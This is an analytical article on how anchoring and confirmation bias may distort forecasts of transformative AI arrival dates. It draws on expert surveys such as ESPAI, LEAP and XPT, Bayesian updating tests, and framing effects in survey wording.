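# Anchoring and self-confirmation in forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

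## What is being forecast, and the two biases

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as the ability to do every job that people now do. AI researchers, practised forecasters and amateurs all produce timelines, and governments and companies consult them to judge how long they have to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that estimates from expert surveys, prediction markets and models built on computing power had all moved from mid-century toward the near term over the past five years.

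Two biases could distort such forecasts. In anchoring, a forecaster's estimate stays too close to a number they already had in mind. In self-confirmation, which psychologists call confirmation bias, a forecaster seeks, weighs or interprets evidence so that it supports the date they already believe. Either bias can make a forecast too early or too late. Psychologists have studied both for about half a century, but mostly with questions unrelated to AI, and few studies have measured either one directly in forecasts of AI timelines.

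### Dates and probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2042 and a 90 percent chance by 2080. Most news reports would shorten this to "2042", the median, which is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The median doesn't show that the forecaster put 40 percent of the probability on the twelve years before 2042, another 40 percent on the thirty-eight years after it, and 10 percent on dates beyond 2080 or on never. A second forecaster who answers 10 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2042 and 90 percent by 2046 has the same median but a very different view. If the milestone still hasn't arrived in 2047, only the second forecaster should be badly surprised.

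Bias is also hard to detect from medians alone. If the first forecaster reads about a breakthrough and moves the 90 percent date from 2080 to 2060 but keeps the median at 2042, a record of only medians will not show that the forecaster reacted.

### Where people record timelines

One-off surveys question a large group once. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Its leader, Katja Grace, lists four rounds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Repeated panels go back to the same people. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters every month. Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions.

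Tournaments add rewards and debate. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. Over four months, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them, with prizes for good written reasons. Forecasting platforms are less structured. On Metaculus, anyone can post a probability and change it at any time, and the site publishes a running aggregate. On prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and readers treat the price as a probability.

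How organisers turn many answers into one date matters for everything that follows. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the 2023 round of ESPAI, in which 2,778 researchers took part. They asked for three pairs of year and probability. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and named the years; the other half received fixed years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and named the probabilities. The team then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution $F_i(t)$, to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

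$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The group's median is the year at which $F(t)$ reaches one half. $F(t)$ combines each respondent's own uncertainty with the disagreement between respondents. The group median can stay the same while some respondents move their forecasts earlier and others move theirs later, so only repeated answers from the same people can show how individuals revise.

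### The milestones

Transformative AI means AI with an effect on society comparable to the industrial revolution's. This definition is awkward to ask about because it describes a consequence rather than a skill, so surveys use narrower stand-ins. After the XPT, for example, the organisers asked about a year in which world economic output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15 percent.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The LEAP definition is stricter. It requires a system on the market to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks involved, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

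Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They define full automation of labor as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and concern what is feasible rather than what is adopted.

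These are different events, although HLMI and full automation of labor are nearly the same. Hadshar discusses Ajeya Cotra's model of the computing power needed for transformative AI. Cotra pointed out that HLMI is a more demanding condition than transformative AI, since machines that merely complement human workers could already transform society. The table lists some of the dates and probabilities that forecasters have given for these events. The ESPAI figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey's newest round. That round had answers from 1,580 researchers, collected in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

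| Milestone | Who answered, and when | Median forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | AI researchers, ESPAI, December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| Full automation of labor | AI researchers, ESPAI, December 2024 | 50% by 2098 | Portfolio |
| AGI, in the LEAP definition | Experts, LEAP, April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, even odds by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| "Advanced AI": one system that passes a two-hour Turing test and three other tests | Superforecasters, XPT, 2022 | 50% by 2060 | Hadshar |
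| AGI as a cheap, full substitute for human labor, or an equally profound change | Superforecasters, survey after the XPT, 2022–23 | 13% by 2070 | Hadshar |
| Transformative AI as output more than 15% above its previous peak | Superforecasters, survey after the XPT, 2022–23 | 3.8% by 2070 | Hadshar |

When the organisers defined transformative AI in terms of economic growth, superforecasters thought it the least likely of the three milestones they were asked about, although Cotra's reasoning implies that it should come before machines that can do everything. Forecasts on Metaculus also vary with the definition. In October 2022, the site's forecasters gave even odds to a "weak" version of AGI by 2028 and to a "strong" version by 2040.

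The LEAP entry's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 percent likely. A single forecaster with exactly those numbers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The same experts gave 2065 as their 75 percent date, again assuming arrival this century, which works out to 60 percent overall. The forecaster's unconditional even-odds year would therefore fall between 2050 and 2065.

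Full automation of labor is the clearest example of a misleading median. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first ESPAI round, the researchers' averaged answers gave full automation a 50 percent chance within 122 years, but also a 10 percent chance within 20.

### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who had received 10, and 45 among those who had received 65. The estimates therefore differed by 20 points, a little over a third of the 55-point difference between the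 arbitrary numbers. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, adjust away from it, and stop too soon.

People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. In a second experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first few steps give a larger result in descending order, and the descending group's median estimate was 2,250, compared with 512 for the ascending group. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little from their partial results. Psychologists now distinguish supplied anchors, which come from outside, from self-generated ones. A year printed in a survey question is a supplied anchor, while a forecaster who starts from their own answer last year is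 using a self-generated one.

Tversky and Kahneman also compared two ways of asking people for a probability distribution, which correspond to the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions in ESPAI. One group named values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each value so that the truth had a 10 percent chance of lying beyond it. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave odds against the truth lying beyond each one. Without bias, the second group's odds should have been 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1.

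Neither group was well calibrated. Events that the first group put at 10 percent happened 24 percent of the time, while events that the second group put at 34 percent on average happened 26 percent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people in the first group started from their best estimate and did not move far enough outward, while people in the second started from the stated value or from even odds. A forecaster who settles on 2042 first and then works outward could make the first group's mistake and put the 10 and 90 percent dates too close to the median. But nobody can yet check a timeline against a known answer, as they can with an air distance.

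### Self-confirmation

Confirmation bias can affect how people search for evidence, how they weigh it, and how they interpret it. For example, a forecaster who expects HLMI around 2060 might mostly read writers who expect the same. She might search closely for flaws in a study that points to 2035 but accept one that points to 2060. Or she might grant that a high benchmark score is genuine but conclude that the benchmark was easier than everyone had thought.

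Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave 48 undergraduates the same evidence, so the subjects did not choose what to read. Half favored capital punishment and half opposed it. Each read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, along with criticisms of each. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduce the subjects' ratings of the studies' quality, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of capital punishment rated the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents rated the pro-deterrence study −2.1 and the other −0.3, so they disliked both, but especially the one that contradicted their view. After reading everything, supporters said they had become more supportive of capital punishment, and opponents more opposed.

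The first finding has held up better than the second. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found the same lopsided ratings, but they objected that the original experiment had no control condition and relied on people's own reports of how their minds had changed. When they randomly assigned different amounts of evidence for and against, both camps moved toward the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent.

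This is a reason not to expect people forecasting timelines to hold firm or move the wrong way when they meet contrary evidence. Guess and Coppock note that people can rate a study poorly and still update on it. Forecasters are more likely to under-react, moving their forecasts in the right direction but by less than they should.

### Why timelines are exposed to both

Forecasters get little feedback on their timelines. Someone who says 2042 will wait many years to learn whether that was sensible, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A forecaster can also be right about next year's benchmarks and learn little about when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups scored about equally well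 on questions about 2025.

Definitions of the milestones also vary, so a forecaster whose date comes into doubt can keep it by changing the event without saying so. The survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used one definition of HLMI for new respondents and an older one for returning ones. In a small Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists, while others expected it years from now.

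*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance that AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Its author published the list after someone misread his views, so that he could refer people to it. Having a public record makes him easier to hold to account. It may also make a later revision more awkward, though the post can't show whether it does.

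A forecaster can pick up a starting number from four sources. The first is the survey question, which may offer specific years or probabilities. The second is the forecaster's own earlier forecast, especially for panel members who answer the same question again. The third is the current performance of AI. Some XPT participants argued for shorter timelines because recent progress had been impressive, and others replied that this anchored too much on the recent past. The fourth is other people's predictions. XPT participants on both sides of the argument cited the opinions of others, and some who favored later dates said that Metaculus forecasts tended to be optimistic about AI.

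## How to tell a bias from a forecast that is rightly stable

A forecaster who gives 2042 as her answer two years in a row may have anchored on the old answer, or she may have learned nothing in between that bears on the date. Calling her answer biased requires a standard for how far it should have moved. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief from evidence.

### How far evidence should move a forecast

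Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability $p$ that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio $L$, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times L$$

Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2040, which is odds of 1 to 4. An AI system then passes a test, and she thinks a pass is three times as likely if HLMI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. Her odds should become 3 to 4, or 43 percent. If she stops at 30 percent, she has under-reacted. The logarithm of the odds is the best scale for measuring the shortfall, because the same evidence should move every forecast by the same distance on that scale. She should have moved 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) but moved 0.54, about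 half.

Her shortfall doesn't reveal its cause. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, model several errors by adding two exponents to the rule:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\alpha}\times L^{\beta}$$

Both exponents equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. A $\beta$ below 1 means that the forecaster discounts the evidence. An $\alpha$ above 1 means that she exaggerates the view she already held, which Augenblick and Rabin treat as a form of confirmation bias. The move from 20 to 30 percent fits $\beta = 0.49$, but it fits $\alpha = 1.4$ just as well. The two errors come apart only when she meets other evidence:

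| Evidence for a forecaster at 20% | Bayes' rule | Discounts evidence ($\beta = 0.49$) | Exaggerates her prior view ($\alpha = 1.4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times likelier if HLMI arrives by 2040 | 43% | 30% | 30% |
| Equally likely either way | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Three times likelier if it does not | 8% | 13% | 5% |

A forecaster who discounts evidence moves too little in both directions. One who exaggerates her prior view moves too far when the evidence agrees with her, and she takes even neutral evidence as support. A study that showed skeptics only impressive AI results couldn't distinguish the two errors, because both would make the skeptics move too little.

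The threefold ratio is a judgment, and two forecasters can disagree about it without either being biased. Forecasters can also update too much rather than too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. If that carries over to AI timelines, forecasters might make too much of a minor benchmark result and too little of a breakthrough.

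### Anchoring as partial adjustment

When a forecaster revises repeatedly, anchoring on the previous answer has a simple form. Let $F(t)$ be the forecast at time $t$ and $B(t)$ the forecast that the evidence then warrants:

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + \lambda\,\bigl(B(t) - F(t-1)\bigr)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the share of the gap that the forecaster closes each time. At $\lambda = 1$ there is no anchoring, and at $\lambda = 0$ the forecast never changes.

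Take a forecaster whose median is 2060 when news arrives that warrants 2040. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and no further news, her next three answers are 2050, 2045 and the middle of 2042. She has moved three times in the same direction because of one event. In general, if $r(t)$ is the revision $F(t) - F(t-1)$, the formula gives

$$r(t) = (1-\lambda)\,r(t-1) + \lambda\,\bigl(B(t) - B(t-1)\bigr)$$

The last term reflects what the forecaster has learned since the previous round. If nobody can predict its direction, each revision will on average be $1-\lambda$ times the one before. Anchoring should therefore produce runs of revisions in the same direction in a forecaster's record.

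An unchanged forecast is weaker evidence of bias. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, found that professional forecasters revise their inflation forecasts rarely but by large amounts. They reproduced this pattern with a model of forecasters who follow Bayes' rule but face a fixed penalty for each revision and care about where the consensus stands. Someone who gives the same date in two rounds of an AI survey may have judged that a small correction wasn't worth the effort.

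### Why a sound probability has no expected drift

Before the test result is in, the forecaster at 20 percent might think the system has a 60 percent chance of passing if HLMI will arrive by 2040 and a 20 percent chance if it won't. Her overall probability of a pass is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28 percent. A pass would raise her forecast to 43 percent, and a failure would lower it to 11 percent. Weighted by the chances of a pass and a failure, the two forecasts average 20 percent, which is her current forecast. If they averaged 25 percent, she would already have reason to say 25 percent.

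Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The best prediction of its next value is always its present value. The philosopher Kevin Dorst disputes that rational beliefs must behave this way, arguing that a person can sometimes rationally predict which way her own beliefs will change. The post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* attacks this claim as a departure from standard Bayesian reasoning. The statistical tests of forecasts all assume the standard view.

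The property applies to the average over all possible outcomes, which can differ from the most likely one. Our forecaster has a 72 percent chance of revising downward, because the test will probably fail. Over five such tests in a row, she would revise downward every time in about a quarter of cases, even with no bias. A pass is less likely but would move her forecast up by much more, which offsets the downward revisions on average. An observer can therefore learn little from a short run of small revisions in one direction unless he knows how large a move in the other direction might have been.

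### Comparing movement with certainty

Augenblick and Rabin turned the martingale property into a test that requires no knowledge of what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure her uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50 percent and zero when she is sure. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule from a correct starting probability, the two must match on average:

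$$E\left[\sum_{t}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[\,p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\,\right]$$

In the example of the forecaster at 20 percent, her uncertainty is 0.16 before the result and averages 0.1397 afterwards, a fall of 0.0203. Her average squared move is 0.28 × 0.229² + 0.72 × 0.089², which is also 0.0203. The two are equal because the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty over one step is $(2p_t - 1)(p_t - p_{t+1})$, which averages zero if the forecaster's next probability is on average the same as her present one.

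A forecaster shows too much movement if she keeps changing her mind without becoming any surer, and too little if she becomes confident with hardly any changes of mind. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, people who discount evidence and people who exaggerate their prior view both show too little movement. But discounting evidence leaves a person less certain than she should be, while strong confirmation bias eventually leaves her too certain.

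In one short series, a forecaster says 40, 50, 60 and then 80 percent. Her movement is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. Her uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.16, a drop of 0.08. She moved slightly less than the standard, as an under-reacting forecaster would.

This proves almost nothing, because the equality holds only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and who has an even chance of avoiding one. Over a hundred days without a gaffe, the probability an observer gives him of winning rises gradually from 50 to 100 percent. The squared daily changes add up to about 0.003, although uncertainty has fallen by 0.25. The observer has made no mistake, because in the other half of cases a gaffe would have cut the probability to zero at once.

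For this reason, the test can sometimes show from one series of forecasts that a person updates too much, but never that they update too little. Someone who starts at 50 percent and follows Bayes' rule has at most a 5 percent chance of total movement above 5 by the time the question resolves. Augenblick and Rabin calculated cautious limits for sets of resolved questions that start at 50 percent, and even 20 questions give no lower limit. With 200, total movement should average 50, and only a total below 14.6 would be suspiciously small.

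They also applied a less cautious version to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers had given for 291 geopolitical events. The volunteers moved their probabilities 20 percent more than their gain in certainty justified. Those who moved them too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. We therefore cannot assume that under-reaction is the usual error in people's forecasts of world events.

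The test has two limitations that matter for AI timelines. First, a forecaster who never looks at a certain kind of evidence but reacts properly to everything else will pass, so the test can miss someone who protects a date by not reading a whole class of sources. Second, the test needs probabilities, not just expected dates. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a rational person could produce any sequence of expected values if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. Someone whose expected date jumps from 2060 to 2035 and back to 2055 may have good reasons if she thinks anything from 2030 to 2200 is possible. To judge her, one needs to know how wide her distribution was at the start.

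### Comparing errors with revisions

Economists who study forecasts have a more direct method, because they eventually learn the answer. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, took the average inflation forecasts of American professionals from 1969 to 2010 and plotted each error against the revision that preceded it:

$$\text{outcome} - F(t) = c + b\,\bigl(F(t) - F(t-1)\bigr) + \text{noise}$$

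If forecasters had used all available information, past revisions would not predict their errors, and the slope $b$ would be zero. Under partial adjustment, $b$ equals $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a slope of 1.23, meaning that when forecasters raised their average forecast by one point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by another 1.23 points. This corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.45, so the forecasters closed a little less than half the gap each quarter.

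A positive slope is not yet evidence of psychological anchoring, because Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that three other explanations also produce it. Some forecasters may not have looked at new data that quarter. Some may avoid large revisions to keep their story consistent for clients, although the same pattern appears among consumers, who have no clients. Or each forecaster may have unreliable private information about the economy and sensibly give it less than full weight. Averaging their forecasts cancels the errors in that information but not the caution, so the average moves too slowly even though no individual has made a mistake.

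This method can't work for transformative AI, because the left-hand side of the equation requires the outcome, which nobody knows. Even after transformative AI arrived, every forecaster's error would be calculated from the same single arrival date.

A related method does not require knowing the outcomes. It tests whether each revision of a forecast is correlated with the previous one, which it would not be if forecasters used information fully. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, found positive correlations in fifty of fifty-one tests on economic and energy forecasts. *Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) also found a positive correlation in forecasts of economic growth for 36 countries, but the coefficient was 0.40 for group averages and 0.20 for individuals. An analyst who had only the averages would have thought individuals were slower to update than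 they were. Most published AI timelines are group figures, so they could mislead in the same way.

### Dates that move without bias

Economists compare forecasts of a fixed quantity, such as growth in 2010. Forecasts of when an event will happen are different, because each day that passes without the event is itself evidence. Pruss (2023), on his philosophy blog, uses Alan Hájek's story of the Cable Guy, who will come between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. and is as likely to come in the morning as in the afternoon. As the morning passes and he doesn't come, the customer rightly shifts toward the afternoon. If every minute is equally likely and he hasn't come by 10 a.m., the probability that he will come in the afternoon is 67 percent. This does not violate the martingale property, because at 8 a.m. there was a one in four chance that he would come by 10, which would have reduced the afternoon's probability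 to zero.

Every AI timeline on record was made when transformative AI had yet to arrive, so even perfect forecasters in that record will tend to move their dates later over time unless other news moves them earlier. How fast their dates move depends on how they think transformative AI will come about.

Suppose a forecaster believes that each year brings a constant 5 percent chance of transformative AI. The chance that it hasn't arrived after $n$ years is $0.95^n$, which reaches one half at $n = \ln 0.5 / \ln 0.95 = 13.5$. If it still hasn't arrived a year later, the same calculation gives 13.5 years again, so the median date moves one year later each year. A record of forecasts that always put AI 15 to 25 years away would likewise fit a constant yearly chance of between 2.7 and 4.5 percent.

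The date can recede faster if the forecaster doesn't know the yearly rate and learns about it from the wait. Suppose she begins with a flat prior, which treats every rate $r$ as equally plausible, and then sees $T$ years without success. High rates become less credible, and the probability density of $r$ becomes $Te^{-rT}$. The chance of waiting at least $s$ more years is

$$\int_0^\infty T e^{-rT}\,e^{-rs}\,dr = \frac{T}{T+s}$$

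which equals one half when $s = T$. After $T$ years without success, the median wait is another $T$ years. Each further year of waiting adds one year to the calendar and one year to the remaining wait, so the date recedes by two years per year. This resembles Lindy's law, which *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, states as a remaining lifetime that grows in proportion to present age.

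The table compares these beliefs with a flat prior, which spreads the probability evenly over thirty years, as the Cable Guy example does over eight hours. The forecaster with the flat prior counts from 1956, which is often taken as the start of AI research.

| Belief about the arrival date | Median at the start of 2026 | Median at the start of 2036, if still waiting | Years receded per year |
|---|---|---|---|
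| Equally likely at any time from 2026 to 2056 | 2041 | 2046 | 0.5 |
| Constant 5% chance each year | mid-2039 | mid-2049 | 1 |
| Unknown constant rate, flat prior, waiting since 1956 | 2096 | 2116 | 2 |

None of these people violates Bayes' rule, although their assumptions may be poor. In particular, a flat prior updated only on the length of the wait ignores everything AI systems have learned to do since 1956. A forecaster who thinks AI is progressing toward a known threshold would update on that progress instead of the time elapsed, and her date might hardly move.

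A forecaster can also change her mind a great deal and still give the same date. Suppose the forecaster who assumed a constant 5 percent chance each year gives the same median, mid-2039, five years later. Her median wait is now 8.5 years instead of 13.5, which implies a yearly chance of 7.8 percent. She has raised her estimate of the yearly chance by more than half, but a reader who sees only the date would think she had ignored five years of evidence.

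Waiting alone never moves the forecast to an earlier date in any of these cases. If forecasts repeatedly move earlier, as AI timelines generally have over the past five years, there must be another explanation. Forecasters may have under-reacted to the evidence and then caught up in stages, or AI progress may have surprised them several times in a row.

### What a real test needs

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to ask the same people the same question more than once, keeping the milestone's definition and the calendar year fixed. Asking about "within 20 years" doesn't keep the year fixed, because it means 2036 to someone who answers in 2016 and 2043 to someone who answers in 2023. Researchers also need each person's probabilities for several calendar years, because medians and group averages can both hide how people revise their forecasts.

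The movement test also needs many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when the squared changes in a dataset add up to at least 3. A jump from 20 to 43 percent contributes 0.05, so reaching 3 would take nearly sixty such jumps. They also simulated forecasters who under-react mildly, with a $\beta$ of 0.85, using independent series that ran until a sound forecaster would be nearly certain. The test detected the bias 13 percent of the time with 10 series, 25 percent with 30 and 63 percent with 100. A thousand researchers forecasting HLMI by 2040 all react to the same news about the same unresolved event, so they provide much less information than a thousand separate questions would.

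Questions about next year's AI results resolve quickly and could be used to measure how well forecasters update, though someone may update well on those and badly on the distant milestone. To test updating on the milestone itself, organizers could ask each forecaster, before a major test result, what probability of HLMI by 2040 she would give after a pass and after a failure. Her two answers, weighted by the chances she gives to a pass and a failure, should average to her present probability. Organizers would ask again after the result. If she had said 43 percent for a pass, and the system passes but she now says 30, she has updated less than she said she would, unless she can point to something else she learned in the meantime.

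## Anchors in the wording of survey questions

Wording effects are easier to detect than slow updating because researchers don't need to know the true date or question anyone twice. They give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. If the groups are large and their answers differ a lot, the wording caused the difference.

Since 2016, Katja Grace's team has randomly assigned each ESPAI respondent either fixed years or fixed probabilities, and the respondent keeps that framing throughout the survey. The team also randomly assigns topics. In 2023, 1,714 people answered questions about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labor. The two milestones are so similar that comparing the answers amounts to a second, less clean experiment on wording.

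### Naming a year or naming a probability

People forecast later dates when they are asked for the probability by a given year than when they are asked for the year that corresponds to a given probability. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes this pattern among both AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, in the 2016 survey and the work to prepare it. AI Impacts called the evidence modest and did not know which framing produced more reliable answers.

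The effect appeared again in 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues gave both groups the same definition of HLMI in the same month. Respondents given fixed probabilities gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away, while those given fixed years gave it an even chance by 2057, 34 years away.

The difference was already present in the raw 2023 answers, before any curve-fitting, as Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. When respondents were given fixed probabilities, their median answers were 5 years for a 10 percent chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50 percent chance. When they were given fixed years, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance within 10 years and a 50 percent chance within 40, twice as long in both cases.

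Anchoring could explain this if people start from the present. Someone asked for a year may count forward from today and stop too soon, giving a date that is too early. Someone asked for a probability may start from zero, because HLMI doesn't exist yet, and not move up far enough. That probability would be too low, which is equivalent to a date that is too late. The same mistake would then push the two groups in opposite directions, and the directions match the survey results.

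This is a conjecture, but it fits better than the idea that respondents started from even odds, as Tversky and Kahneman suggested people may do when they have to state a probability. Starting from even odds should have led respondents with fixed years to give unusually high probabilities for early dates, where the right answer is well below 50 percent. But they gave HLMI only a 10 percent chance within 10 years, while the other group had already reached 10 percent at 5 years.

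The difference may also come from how people handle small probabilities. At least half of the respondents who had to give a probability of full automation within ten years answered zero. Some of them may have meant "very unlikely" and rounded down, which would make their forecasts look later than they are. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities can't round down like this, because they have to give a number of years for 10 percent even if they doubt the milestone will ever arrive. A few enormous answers raised the mean for an even chance of full automation to about 784,000 years, although 85 percent of respondents answered 200 years or less.

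ESPAI can't separate these explanations because its two framings require different kinds of answer. To test whether the printed numbers act as anchors, a survey team would have to change the numbers and keep the kind of answer the same. In 2023, all respondents given fixed years estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team could instead ask half of this group about 20, 40 and 80 years, then compare the two halves' answers for 20 and 40 years. This would be the closest equivalent of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, since the added years contain no information about AI.

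### Tasks or occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecast date by decades. For each survey round, the table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50 percent. The first three rows are from Grace and colleagues. The last row covers the round reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its dates are from Portfolio.

| Round | Respondents in the round | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
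|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI series often appears as 2061, 2059, 2047 and 2042. Grace's team first reported 2059 for the 2022 round, then revised it to 2060 after making small changes to their code and data cleaning.

Each round had different respondents, so the series can't show how much any one researcher's views changed. The team invited authors from two machine-learning conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023 and 2024, but the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar views to the rest.

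The choice of milestone also affects how researchers seem to have updated their forecasts. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the full-automation date moved 28 years later. Taken alone, the first change would suggest that researchers had barely reacted to six years of AI progress, and the second that they had become more skeptical. Over the following year both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and full automation by 48.

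The gap is hard to justify from the definitions. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as a weakness of expert surveys, but they describe HLMI as machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A gap would make sense under that definition, because machines could do most professions before they could do all of them, but not under ESPAI's.

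Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. They told only the respondents asked about HLMI to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may have taken full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, despite being told to consider only feasibility. Others may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. In each case, the gap would come from respondents forecasting different events rather than from anchoring.

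Another possible explanation is closer to anchoring. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and gave a date for it. The most common suggestions were computer and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in science. By the time they reached the main question, respondents already had a late date in mind, and full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated. Respondents asked about HLMI had no such date to start from.

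But thinking about the hardest occupation may also improve a forecast. A person who answers quickly about "every task" might picture writing and programming and forget about surgery. If so, the list of occupations corrected an error and the HLMI dates are too early. The team could test whether the order matters by asking a random half of the respondents about full automation first. A difference between the halves would show that the earlier questions affect the answer, but not which half forecast better.

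A third way of asking gave a result close to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what share of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. At the same average speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation when researchers were asked directly. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because matching people in one area of AI is easier than beating them at everything, and the calculation ignores any acceleration.

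### Wording compared with disagreement

The table shows how much people disagreed when they answered the same question, for comparison with the effects of wording. It gives raw answers from 2023, as reported by Adamczewski. Seventy percent of answers fall between the 15th and 85th percentiles.

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
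| Years until a 50% chance of full automation | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of full automation within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

Whether the survey question fixed the years or the probabilities changed the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by about 20 years. Among people asked about the same milestone with the same framing, the range was about twice as wide, from 7 to 50 years, so framing can't explain most of the disagreement about HLMI.

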